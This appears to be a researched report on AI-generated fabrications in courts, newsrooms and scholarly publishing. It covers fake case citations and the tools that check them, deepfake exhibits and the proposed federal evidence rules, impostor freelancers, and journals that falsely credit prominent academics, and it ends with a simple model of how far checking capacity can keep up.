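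Demir tested how some newer models, mostly small and cheap ones, respond when the right authority is missing. Each question showed a passage from a court opinion and asked which of five holdings (statements of what a court decided) belonged to the case it cited, with "none of these" as a sixth option. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was the right answer. Six language models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions, depending on the model. A lawyer creates much the same situation by asking for a case that supports a point no court has accepted.

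The most cautious model, Jev, gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. It chose a wrong holding in 30% of the questions that had no correct option, but answered "none of these" in 26% of the questions that did have one. Wrongly answering "none of these" is usually the better mistake for a lawyer, because it leads to an extra search, while a wrong holding may end up in a brief.

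### Software that checks legal citations

Checking whether a citation exists is simpler in law than in science because software can look up the citation itself instead of comparing titles. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service from the Free Law Project, a US non-profit. The service flags any citation it can't find in the project's database, CourtListener, which holds more than 18 million citations. A person can look up one citation at a time, and developers can check a whole brief at once.

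The lookup shows only that a case exists, not whether it supports the argument or whether a later court has overturned it. Commercial services track overturned decisions for a fee, and the Free Law Project is building a free alternative. Hicks also describes a test by the legal AI company Harvey, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up, an error that can occur in a brief whose citations are all correct.

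Liu and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do more of this work. They took excerpts from old appellate briefs and added non-existent cases, mismatched names, wrong page references, altered quotations and misstated holdings. The agents could search CourtListener and the web.

| Checker | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58% | 37% |
| GPT-5 agent | 84% | 41% |
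| Gemini 2.5 Flash agent | 67% | 17% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63% | 76% |

About a quarter of the citations in the full set contained an error, presumably far more than in ordinary briefs. By a rough calculation from these figures, the GPT-5 agent raised about 40 false flags for every 100 sound citations, and Claude Code raised about six. If only one citation in 100 were faulty, about one in 50 of the GPT-5 agent's flags would be correct, and about one in 11 of Claude Code's.

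Many false alarms came from gaps in the free databases. Of the 132 genuine citations in the test that CourtListener could not find, the Gemini agent wrongly flagged 66% and the GPT-5 agent 25%, because GPT-5 more often checked other sources before deciding. Missing page numbers also make wrong page references harder to catch. The GPT-5 agent caught only 53% of them, up from 18% in the team's earlier summary.

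The agent did better on altered quotations, catching 95%, and on misstated holdings, catching 83%. The second figure may overstate the agent's ability. The test included 300 model-written summaries of a case's main holding, and 258 of them were wrong, so an agent that flagged every summary would have scored well.

Whole briefs would also be harder to check than the excerpts, which had a median of two citations. The GPT-5 agent reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts, and the longest brief the team collected had more than 1,000 citations. But the agents found over ten mistakes that human authors had made in the original briefs, so they can already help a lawyer who wants a second check before filing.

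In their summary of the research, Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen documents at or before filing. As with journals, filers could then fix honest mistakes themselves. Liu and colleagues note that Los Angeles County has begun using AI to look for defects in another kind of paperwork, default judgments. It is unclear how many court clerks already use citation checkers.

Some judges instead require the filer to supply the authorities. One in Montana ordered a self-represented litigant to file paper copies of every authority cited. A model can invent the copy as well, as happened in *Mata*, but a clerk can at least compare the copy with the official version.

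### More filings for the same judges

Checking citations takes time from other cases. Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo, whose court in Laredo is among the busiest in the United States, sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited only one real case, which had come from the other side. She wrote that the court had "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations". In New York, Judge Lee Dunst complained of having to study the law on lawyers' misconduct for a routine motion. A dissenting appeals judge quoted in UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* said errors in a brief had made the court's work harder than it should have been. The majority only reminded the lawyer to take more care.

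These are complaints about individual cases, and nobody seems to have measured the total time lost. There is better evidence that the number of filings is growing. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For about two decades, roughly 11% involved someone without a lawyer, and even the 2008 financial crisis barely changed that share. By the 2025 fiscal year it had risen to 16.8%. The increase was concentrated in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where a complaint is mainly a well-organised account of what happened. Patent and securities fraud cases, which need sustained expertise, showed essentially no increase.

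The cases also generate more paperwork. Shah and Levy counted the docket entries (such as motions, responses and orders) that self-represented cases produced in their first 180 days. By the second quarter of 2025, the number per court was 158% above its level before AI. The increase came from both more cases and more activity in each one. The cases were not ending any sooner.

Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise, because everyone gained access to language models at about the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. But the timing and the pattern across types of case both fit that explanation. They also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, and the share it flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. The detector had wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT.

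A second study, *The New Pro Se* (2026), found that complaints drafted with AI contain more citations than others, which gives courts more to check. It examined 12,842 complaints by self-represented litigants and, after allowing for false alarms, estimated that 13.9% of recent ones showed signs of AI in the writing, not counting those written on standard forms. These complaints came disproportionately from first-time filers. They were no more likely to succeed, and judges dismissed them more often and earlier. The study doesn't show how many of the citations were fake.

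The two studies also give some idea of how many fabrications the courts could be missing. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that self-represented people filed an average of about 23,000 new federal suits a year between 2005 and 2022. If 14% to 18% of that many complaints contained AI text, federal courts alone would receive between 3,200 and 4,100 such complaints a year. Charlotin's database has 885 US entries for self-represented litigants from all courts and all years. Most of the complaints with AI text may contain no fake cases, because a complaint mostly sets out facts and some people check what a chatbot gives them. But the later motions and briefs in the same lawsuits rely much more on case law.

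### Fabrications in judges' own orders

Judges and their staff use the same tools. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* cites a Northwestern University study in which over 60% of federal judges said they used AI in their judicial work. That figure includes many harmless uses as well as the kind that led Judges Neals and Wingate to withdraw their opinions. By April 2026, 16 of the 1,345 incidents in Charlotin's database involved judges, according to an updated version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*. One entry from January 2026 attributes four fabricated cases to a judge in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh.

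The sixteen incidents involving judges are few compared with the hundreds involving lawyers, but judges' errors may also be harder to catch. No opponent reads an order before the judge issues it. Afterwards, the losing side has a reason to check the citations but may not be able to afford it, and the winning side has little reason to point out a mistake. An invented case in a published opinion could also mislead later courts and lawyers, who could cite that real opinion as support for it.

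Fabricated cases can spread by accident even when everyone involved knows they are fake. In *Mata*, Schwartz and his firm hired lawyers to defend them against sanctions. Those lawyers listed three of ChatGPT's invented cases among the authorities in the first version of their brief and had to correct it.

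## Forged recordings, images and documents as evidence

A clerk can look up a cited case in court records, but there is no similar record of genuine voicemails, photographs and text messages to check an exhibit against. The court has to rely on people who know where the exhibit came from, on the file itself, and on how well the exhibit fits the other evidence.

### How an exhibit gets in

In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side offering an exhibit to produce enough evidence "to support a finding" that the exhibit is what that side claims. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, calls this a low standard. The judge only has to decide that a reasonable jury could believe the exhibit is genuine, even if the judge doesn't.

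Suppose a woman suing her former husband wants to play a threatening voicemail. She testifies that she received it and recognises his voice, which will usually be enough for the judge to admit it. His lawyer can cross-examine her or call a forensic expert, and he can deny making the call. The jury then decides whom to believe. But she could be honestly mistaken if someone else cloned his voice.

Some exhibits don't even need a witness. Rule 902 treats newspapers and sealed public records, among other things, as self-authenticating.

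The low bar made more sense when making a convincing forgery took skill. The committee notes that anyone can now make a deepfake (a realistic fake produced with AI) with little effort or expense.

### The videos in *Mendones*

The plaintiffs in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, represented themselves. In March 2025 they asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the important facts are not in genuine dispute. According to DDG's *When Deepfakes Enter the Courtroom*, they supported the request with videos, photographs and screenshots of messages, which they presented as witness testimony or admissions.

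Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected nine of the exhibits, including two, 6A and 6C, that supposedly showed a person called Geri Haas speaking. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes a part of her order that contrasts these two with exhibit 36, another recording said to show Haas, which was not among the nine. Most judges won't have a second recording to compare.

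She wrote that the people in the fake videos spoke in a monotone, did not pause where you would expect and seemed "generally robotic", according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*. Their mouth movements also did not match their words. TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony* adds that the face was fuzzy and its expressions repeated.

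The judge ordered the plaintiffs to explain. They replied, in part, that they had captured the evidence on an iPhone 6 Plus running version 12.5.5 of Apple's software. EDRM quotes the judge's answer that Apple did not introduce its own AI features until version 18, and that those features need a much newer phone. The phone's software therefore could not explain the signs of AI.

On 9 September 2025 she dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring it again. In early November she refused to reconsider.

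The videos in *Mendones* were so poor that the judge could tell they were fake by watching them. Better fakes would not have aroused her suspicion that way, though questioning might still have discredited the story about the phone.

Fabricated recordings got much further in a federal case in Texas, where they helped get someone indicted over something that never happened. A confidential informant had given them to the government. The government dropped the case without explaining why on the docket, and the fabrication became public only when a court later sentenced the informant for obstructing justice. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, stresses that nobody has established whether AI produced the recordings. Nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed them.

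The rulemakers learned of the Texas case from a judge's survey response. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, asked all federal trial and bankruptcy judges and the judges of two specialist courts about deepfakes. Of the 931 who replied (45%), only 15 said a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake, and most of those had seen it happen once. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) gives the same figures.

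The survey shows that such disputes are rare in federal courts, but it doesn't measure how common fakes are, because it leaves out fakes that nobody questioned and some of the challenged recordings may have been genuine. State courts may also see more fakes than federal courts do. Brinsa mentions a Virginia state judge who called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

### Whether people or software can tell

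Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. Their abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), reports that participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance overall. They performed at chance on images and audio and below chance on video and text.

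Participants were too ready to accept synthetic images and audio as genuine and to dismiss genuine video and text as fake. Legal training did not help. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, and they were most confident about the medium they judged worst. Jurors may therefore feel sure that a video is real or fake without good reason.

The score depends heavily on the items, which averaged only about seven per medium, and a different selection could easily have moved the result a little above chance. People can only do reliably worse than guessing if some of the items are misleading, such as a real video that happens to look artificial. A jury also hears where an exhibit came from and what other evidence supports it. The study is still good evidence that people can't rely on their eyes and ears alone.

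Software may not solve the problem. On 15 October 2026 the committee heard from an expert panel that included Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, and Devin Norder, a product manager at Meta. Brinsa reports that Anderson did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images, because the images keep improving. Norder said people can't distinguish the output of recent models from authentic material. These well-informed opinions don't measure how often detectors fail. Both panellists have also worked on systems for labelling AI media, which become more valuable if detection doesn't work.

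One kind of label is a watermark, a hidden signal that a company's software adds to whatever it generates. Finding a watermark is strong evidence that AI was involved, but its absence proves very little because a forger can choose a program that doesn't add one. Anderson also said that each company has its own system, so there is no universal check, and that watermarks will never be completely reliable.

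As with citation checkers, even a fairly accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms if courts ran it on every recording. As an invented example, suppose it catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings, and that 1% of the recordings offered as evidence are fake. Only 15% of its flags would be right. If courts used it only when an opponent had given a good reason for suspicion, and 30% of those recordings were fake, 89% of its flags would be right. Real exhibits may be harder for the software than the files in a published test, because a recording may have gone through several messaging apps before it reaches the court and, as with scientific images, compression removes detail that a detector needs.

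### Real evidence dismissed as fake

If the former husband in the voicemail example really did leave the threat, he can still claim that someone cloned his voice, and this claim becomes more believable as voice cloning becomes better known. Lawyers call this advantage the "liar's dividend".

Even when such claims fail, an honest opponent may have to pay an expert to defend a genuine recording. If the claims succeed, a court may ignore true evidence. The participants in Wang's study made this mistake with video and text even without a lawyer encouraging them.

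US courts had ways to deal with baseless claims of fabrication before generative AI was widely available. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defence had made no effort to connect it to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court overturned a judgment for the defendant after the defence lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

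Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, describes the Ontario case *R. v. Medow*. The court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving, but it rejected the claim that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage because nothing supported it. Mach (2026), in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules*, reports that Canadian lawyers expect more deepfakes in court and more accusations that real evidence is fake.

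### A draft rule kept in reserve

The US committee has drafted a new Rule 901(c) to guard against both mistakes. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an exhibit would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The exhibit would then be admissible only if the side offering it persuaded the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. The challenger would normally have to give notice before the trial. Even if the judge admitted the exhibit, the other side could still challenge it in front of the jury.

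The former husband, for example, might produce phone records that show no call to his former wife that day. Her testimony that she recognised his voice would then probably no longer be enough. The draft's explanatory note says that a witness's knowledge will not ordinarily meet the higher standard, because a good fake could deceive the witness too. She might need the original file or her own phone company's records.

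Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, has proposed listing eight facts that could support a challenge:

- missing or unusual metadata (the information stored with a file about when and how a device made it)
- inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or signs of compression
- a copy offered without the original file
- gaps in the record of who held the file
- glitches in the sound or its timing
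- the other side's known use of generative AI tools
- independent evidence that contradicts the exhibit

Brinsa points out that at most two of these concern what a person can see or hear in the exhibit. This is sensible if people are as bad at spotting fakes as Wang's study suggests. But it makes the exhibit harder to challenge for anyone who can't get the original file, which the person they suspect of forging it often has.

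Wang, Cerrone and Sevier propose making challenges easier by letting a "specific, articulable basis" for suspecting AI trigger the higher standard. Judges would then routinely consider software, the file's history and expert help, without treating any one tool as decisive.

| Approach | What the challenger must show | What the side offering the exhibit must show |
|---|---|---|
| Current Rule 901 | Nothing in particular | Enough for a reasonable jury to find it genuine |
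| Draft Rule 901(c) | Enough for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated it | That it is more likely than not authentic |
| Wang, Cerrone and Sevier | A specific reason to believe that AI generated or materially altered it | That it is more likely than not authentic |

The lower threshold would help people who can't afford to hire an expert before they have seen the original file. It would also make it easier for dishonest litigants to delay a case and make their opponents pay to defend real evidence. The better threshold depends on how common fakes are compared with false accusations, and nobody has good figures for either.

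The draft also covers only generative AI. Someone could have strong evidence that a document is forged without knowing whether the forger used AI or ordinary editing software. It seems odd for the standard of proof to depend on which tool was used. The committee is considering whether the rule should cover other kinds of AI. The draft would have done little about the Texas indictment, because it relies on an opponent to raise a challenge, and a defendant normally can't contest the evidence until after being charged.

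The law professor Rebecca Delfino had earlier proposed that judges instead of juries determine whether evidence is authentic, because studies were beginning to show that jurors can't detect deepfakes. According to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, she said the committee dismissed the idea "out of hand". The finding that legal training gave no advantage weakens the case for her proposal if judges decide by watching and listening, but judges could still be better than jurors at weighing metadata and expert reports.

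The main argument against adopting any deepfake rule now is that courts have seen few cases. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* explains that the committee decided in 2025 to keep its draft ready in case problems arose. In May 2026 the committee still thought an amendment unwarranted. It hopes the draft will save time later, but Delfino warned that judges might wait three to five years for new tools, and AI video can improve a great deal in that time.

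### Rule 707 and evidence openly made by AI

The committee has made more progress with proposed Rule 707, which addresses a different problem. It would apply when a party openly offers AI output without an expert witness, for a purpose that would normally require one. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the example of a malpractice case in which an AI diagnostic report concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis. The party offering the report would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, as a party must for a human expert's testimony. The rule would not help with a forged recording, because the forger would not disclose that AI made it.

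In its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, the American College of Trial Lawyers argues for the rule on the grounds that AI output often works like expert testimony, so parties shouldn't be able to avoid the safeguards by leaving out the expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already do this, especially in criminal cases.

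The Department of Justice thinks the existing rule on experts is enough. The American Association for Justice feared that the proposal would also cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others worried that only wealthy litigants could afford the necessary experts. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) objected that the proposed text would probably encourage unreliable evidence.

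The proposal received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The committee then changed "machine-generated" to "artificial intelligence", which should exclude some routine evidence from the rule, although the definition is still broad. It also required advance notice and, in all but exceptional circumstances, an expert. These changes partly address the fear of unreliable evidence but make the cost problem worse.

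In May 2026 the committee chose not to send the revised version out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for at least three years.

By late 2026 neither Rule 707 nor the deepfake provision was close to adoption. The committee discussed deepfakes again in October. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, had earlier said a year's delay was reasonable if it helped get the rule right. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) invites comments until 15 February 2027 on two other evidence rules, 104 and 902. Those amendments would clarify general standards of proof and make it easier to authenticate the public records of Indian tribes, but they don't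 address deepfakes.

### State courts and Canada

Federal rules don't bind state courts, which heard *Mendones* and hear most family disputes. Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025) notes that some states are pursuing their own initiatives on AI evidence.

Canada has relied on guidance instead of a new rule. The Canadian Judicial Council has published advice on how judges can apply existing law to possible deepfakes. Lee explains that the advice is not binding and directs judges to familiar questions about where the evidence came from, who has held it, how reliable it is and whether the other side can test it through cross-examination. It tells judges not to accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists, but also not to dismiss it without consideration.

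The council can update this guidance much faster than the US committee can change a rule. But the guidance does not set a threshold like the one in draft Rule 901(c), so two judges could reasonably ask for different amounts of proof before investigating the same recording.

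## Newsrooms, magazines and book publishers

A newspaper editor chooses the story, usually knows the reporter, and trusts that the reporter spoke to the people quoted. Some magazines also employ fact-checkers, who go through an article and contact its sources again. Book publishers mostly leave fact-checking to authors, whose contracts make them responsible for accuracy. This system is weakest for work by people the editor has never met and for material bought from another company, which the buyer may assume someone else has checked.

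### The summer reading list

On Sunday 18 May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a summer reading list of 15 books. Ten of them did not exist, according to Gizmodo's *Chicago Paper Publishes ‘Summer Reading List’ of Fake Books Created With AI*. The authors were real, which made the list look plausible. One of the invented books was *Tidewater*, a novel attributed to Isabel Allende.

The writer, Marco Buscaglia, told 404 Media that he had produced the list partly with AI (*Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*). He said he normally checked such material but had not done so this time. The list was part of a 64-page supplement that the newspaper had licensed from King Features, which is owned by the publisher Hearst. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* also distributed the supplement.

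Nobody at the *Sun-Times* had read the supplement before printing it. Willison (2025) quotes a spokesman for the paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, as saying that the company had historically not reviewed inserts from King Features, mainly because they came from a newspaper publisher. It is unclear whether anyone at King Features had looked up the fifteen books, which would have taken a few minutes in a library catalogue.

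Readers found the problem within two days. A book podcaster known as Tina Books posted a picture of the page, and the novelist Rachael King spread it on social media, Futurism reports. King Features fired Buscaglia, according to Fortune (2025). In NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*, he accepts all the blame and says the paper trusted that the content it bought was accurate. That trust is also why his mistake reached the readers of two big newspapers.

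### The freelancer and the town of Gravemont

The second case came to light after a freelancer calling herself Margaux Blanchard offered the editor Jacob Furedi a story about Gravemont, supposedly a disused mining town in Colorado. Furedi could find nothing about the town online and soon realised that it did not exist, according to The Mill. He contacted Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, which began looking into Blanchard's other work.

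In August 2025, *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles* (Tobitt, 2025) reported that both publications had taken down features by Blanchard because they appeared to be AI-generated fiction. Blanchard's byline had appeared in six British and American publications, according to TheWrap's *Publications Including Wired, Business Insider Take Down Apparently Fake Articles*.

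*Wired*'s article, about couples who married inside online games such as Minecraft, quoted several people who do not appear to exist. Tobitt explains in *Wired says 'AI-written' story did not have 'proper fact-check process'* that the magazine became suspicious only when Blanchard asked for an unusual method of payment. *Wired* has fact-checkers, but the article had not gone through the full fact-checking process. The magazine also said that editors should always be confident that writers are who they say they are, according to MediaPost's *'Wired' And 'Business Insider' Take Down AI-Generated Articles*.

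A fact-checker who tried to reach the couples would probably have stopped the article, although a determined fraudster could have supplied email addresses and replied as them. Furedi's check was simpler and worked before he had published anything. He was lucky that the story depended on a place, because it is easier to show that a town does not exist than that a private person with a common name does not.

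*Wired* removed its article in May, but Index on Censorship, a free-expression organisation, was still removing one by the same author in August, after Press Gazette raised concerns. Scientific publishers can compare suspicious manuscripts through the STM Integrity Hub, but the editors in this case depended on one of them contacting a reporter.

### An accurate story by an impostor

On 19 June 2026, the news section of *Science* published an article about how the heartbeat affects the brain, under the name of Caroline Williams, an established British science journalist. Williams had not written it. An impostor had used her name and presented her past articles as their own. *Science* paid the impostor and removed the article on 16 September (Cutts, 2026, *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked*).

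The article was accurate except for two quotes that came from other writers' stories, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline*. The impostor had emailed real scientists under Williams's name, including some whom Williams had known for years, and asked them for quotes. At least one scientist found the tone of the email odd. A checker might have noticed the source of the two quotes, but a fact-check of the kind that *Wired* skipped might also have passed the article.

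*Science* had no check on the writer's identity. John Travis, its managing news editor, said his team and the sources had communicated with the impostor only by email. A phone call to a number the magazine had found itself, or a message to one of Williams's known accounts, would have exposed the fraud.

Editors at other magazines detected the impersonation first. The impostor wrote to *Nature* on 24 August, proposing an article on mental illness and the sense of one's own body. The pitch named no researchers and linked to none of the studies it mentioned. Even so, two experienced editors, one of whom knew Williams personally, exchanged several rounds of emails with the impostor before becoming suspicious. *Nature*'s features editor, Brendan Maher, then told Williams, as did editors elsewhere. She posted a warning on LinkedIn, which an editor at *Science* saw.

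Another magazine, *Undark*, declined a pitch from the same impostor because the idea didn't suit it. Tom Zeller Jr., who runs *Undark* and wrote the *Columbia Journalism Review* article, acknowledges that his team had not noticed the scam.

*Science* has since begun to require a video call with every journalist, according to an account that Looi (2026) heard at a conference and reports in *The age of impersonators and AI*. Looi's team plans to confirm identities through a second channel besides email. Some editors at the conference also suggested asking people to touch their face during the call, in case an AI filter was disguising it.

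A conversation can also show whether a writer knows the subject. *Undark* received an elaborate proposal about a US programme that drafted men with low IQ scores into the Vietnam War. The writer declined a video meeting but eventually agreed to a voice call. She sounded very young and did not know the material in her own pitch.

Calls take time and protect against some kinds of fraud better than others. An editor can reach a known journalist through contact details from an independent source, but a call to a newcomer shows that the person exists, not that they did the reporting. Maher said he now has to mistrust anyone new who approaches him, and he disliked the effect on junior journalists. Editors who commission only people they know would stop many impostors but would also turn away honest beginners.

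### Why these cases do not give a detection rate

Press Gazette keeps finding similar cases. *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* (Waugh, 2026) describes an invented expert whom journalists had quoted. Two weeks earlier, *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist* (Waugh, 2026) raised questions about four more prolific writers on cryptocurrency. Press Gazette also keeps a running list of AI mistakes in the press, *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), which includes *The New York Times*.

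Like Charlotin's database of court cases, this list doesn't show what share of fabrications editors stop, or whether newspapers do better than magazines. It probably also overrepresents clumsy fabrications. Anyone who follows fiction could recognise that Allende had not published *Tidewater*, whereas an invented remark by an ordinary shopper in a local news story might never attract attention.

The Williams impostor came closest to testing several gatekeepers with similar material. *Science* published an article, *Nature* caught the deception after a lengthy exchange, and *Undark* turned down the idea for another reason. Three magazines are too few to estimate a detection rate, and we don't know how many others received pitches. Researchers could get a better estimate by sending invented stories to a random sample of editors, as Bohannon did with journals, though they would have to withdraw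 any accepted story before publication.

Trade books are even harder to assess from these cases. The reading list contained books that nobody had published, so it doesn't show how often publishers let fabrications into real books.

### Machine-written text without invented facts

AI writing and fabricated facts can each occur without the other, though editors often discuss them as one problem. *The Martello Journal*, a small literary magazine, apologised on 3 December 2026 for publishing material that it was very confident a contributor had generated with AI. Anonymous tipsters had sent it an analysis of the contributor's other work. The contributor denied the allegation, and the magazine withheld the contributor's name because its editors were not experts in AI detection (The Martello Journal (2026), in *We Got Hosed*).

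If the allegation is true, the contributor misled the magazine about who wrote the work. That matters to a literary magazine, but it differs from presenting invented people as real witnesses, as *Wired*'s freelancer did. Entirely machine-written fiction need not make any false claim about the world, and a journalist can invent a quote without a computer.

The two problems also need different checks. An AI-text detector can't show whether a quoted person exists. Columbia Journalism Review reports that after *Science* published the Williams impostor's article, an analysis of the pitch and first draft with the detector Pangram suggested that the impostor had relied heavily on AI, yet the article was largely accurate. Running a detector on the pitch might have prompted *Science* to ask more questions, but it might also flag a pitch from an honest journalist who had used a chatbot to tidy the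 prose.

*Undark* prohibits AI-written pitches and drafts and makes freelancers tick a box to confirm that they have read this policy. Zeller writes that the box has made no difference. It gives the magazine a clear reason to reject a submission, but writers who are willing to lie about authorship can still tick it.

### Keeping up with the volume

Machine-written text makes fabrication harder to catch if it uses up the time editors would otherwise spend on checking. This can happen quickly to a small staff. Neil Clarke, editor of the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, banned about 100 people in January 2023, mostly for submitting machine-written stories, and more than 500 in the first 20 days of February. He closed submissions on 20 February and reopened them in March.

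Even an obvious fake takes time to reject. If an editor needs two minutes for each, rejecting 500 takes nearly 17 hours. That editor is probably also editing and publishing the next issue. Closing submissions stops the fakes, but it also shuts out honest writers.

After reopening, Clarke compared his approach to filtering spam. His software looks for suspicious patterns and can move a story back in the queue instead of rejecting it automatically. This is a sensible way to use an imperfect filter, because a false alarm delays an honest author's story but doesn't lead to an accusation or a ban. Staff still have to read the suspicious stories, but they can read the others first. *Clarkesworld* also bars stories written or developed with AI, which is simpler than deciding how much machine help is acceptable.

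In September 2023 Amazon capped new titles on Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service, at three a day per account. One account could still add more than 1,000 books a year, far more than an ordinary author could write, so the cap restricts only mass production. Limits on submissions can make a gatekeeper's workload manageable, but someone still has to check whether the content is true.

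### Journals that borrow professors' names

Better checking can't help if the supposed gatekeeper is part of the deception. Times Higher Education's *‘AI slop’ papers published under prominent academics’ names* (November 2026) reported that a group of little-known journals had published AI-generated papers under the names of professors who had not written them.

Alan Said, a computer scientist at the University of Gothenburg, discovered the fake papers when Google Scholar automatically alerted him to a new paper under his name. The paper, on intelligent systems and sustainable development, was close enough to his field that he might have written something like it. He said he could tell from a look at the text and references that AI had produced it (机器之心, *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者，Hinton、李飞飞、LeCun、吴恩达等中招*, 2026).

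Said complained to the company that had registered the journal's web address, which replied that the article was gone. But the journal had kept the paper and put someone else's name on it, and two days later it changed the name again. Said then found two more journals with a similar design and the same editors. One of them had published dozens of papers under the names of well-known researchers, including Fei-Fei Li and Christopher Manning of Stanford and Stuart Russell of Berkeley.

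The famous names presumably make the journals look respectable. *Times Higher Education* reports a concern that doctoral students could be tempted to submit their own work to them. A student who checked the list of contributors, normally a reasonable way to judge an unfamiliar journal, would be reassured.

These papers also create a problem for citation checkers. Unlike a hallucinated reference, a reference to one of them leads to an existing document with a matching title and authors, so a checker that accepts a Google Scholar record would pass it. Someone has to notice that the named author did not write the paper, and that author is best placed to do so. Alerts like the one Said received help, but only researchers who have set them up get them, and a complaint to one journal doesn't affect its sister titles. Search services could do more by removing a whole journal once they have confirmed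 that it invents authorship.

### The university presses' charter

Two days after that investigation appeared, a group of university presses announced a charter intended to distinguish careful publishers from careless ones. Seven presses founded it, led by Cambridge and Bristol. Society for Scholarly Publishing's *University Presses Unite as AI and Financial Pressures Threaten Scholarly Publishing* (2026) lists six commitments:

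- to put quality, integrity and trust at the heart of scholarly publishing
- to be more open about publishing services, their value and the choices publishers make
- to develop responsible approaches to AI
- to widen participation in creating and sharing knowledge
- to support responsible ways of assessing research
- to work with the scholarly communities they serve

According to the announcement, this means putting quality above the volume of content and keeping human judgment at the centre of AI. Mandy Hill, managing director of Cambridge University Press, said some publishers were not prioritising rigorous peer review as people produced more papers more quickly. She argued that university presses have different motives from commercial ones because they "make money in order to publish". That is a plausible reason to expect more caution from them, although university presses also need income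 and Hill has an interest in the comparison.

The announcement counted 108 signatories in 26 countries. *AUPresses Welcomes Announcement of University Press Charter* (2026), from the Association of University Presses, which hosts the charter, gives 138 in 31 countries. It says the founders invite signatories to demonstrate the steps they have taken, which could be useful if presses publish figures. The listed commitments do not mention checking references, asking for original data or confirming authors' identities, so a press could sign without changing how it screens manuscripts.

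The commitment on research assessment could eventually matter more than any of these checks. Universities that reward staff for the number of papers they publish create demand for paper mills and quick journals, and publishers can't change that alone. Albanese (2026) reports in *Facing Uncertainty, University Press 'Charter' Calls for a Commitment to Scholarly Publishing* that several of the British presses plan to take the discussion to universities, funders and policymakers.

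## Whether checking can grow as fast as generation

Universities that judge researchers by their number of papers encourage them to write more, and language models make that easier. Nearly every defence described so far takes some human time per submission, even if only to look at a software flag. If submissions grow faster than the number of people available to check them, more fabrications will go undetected, and a simple model gives an estimate of how many more.

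### A model with limited capacity

Suppose a gatekeeper receives *N* submissions, and a share *f* of them are fabricated. Reviewers and staff have time to check *k* submissions, chosen at random, and each check catches a fabrication with probability *s*. The number of fabrications that get past is

*N* × *f* × (1 − *s* × min(1, *k*/*N*)).

The last term, min(1, *k*/*N*), is the share of submissions that somebody checks. The table shows examples with *f* = 1%, and all the inputs are illustrative.

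| Situation | Submissions | Capacity | Detection rate | Fabrications | Caught | Get past |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything checked | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Four times the submissions | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50% | 400 | 50 | 350 |
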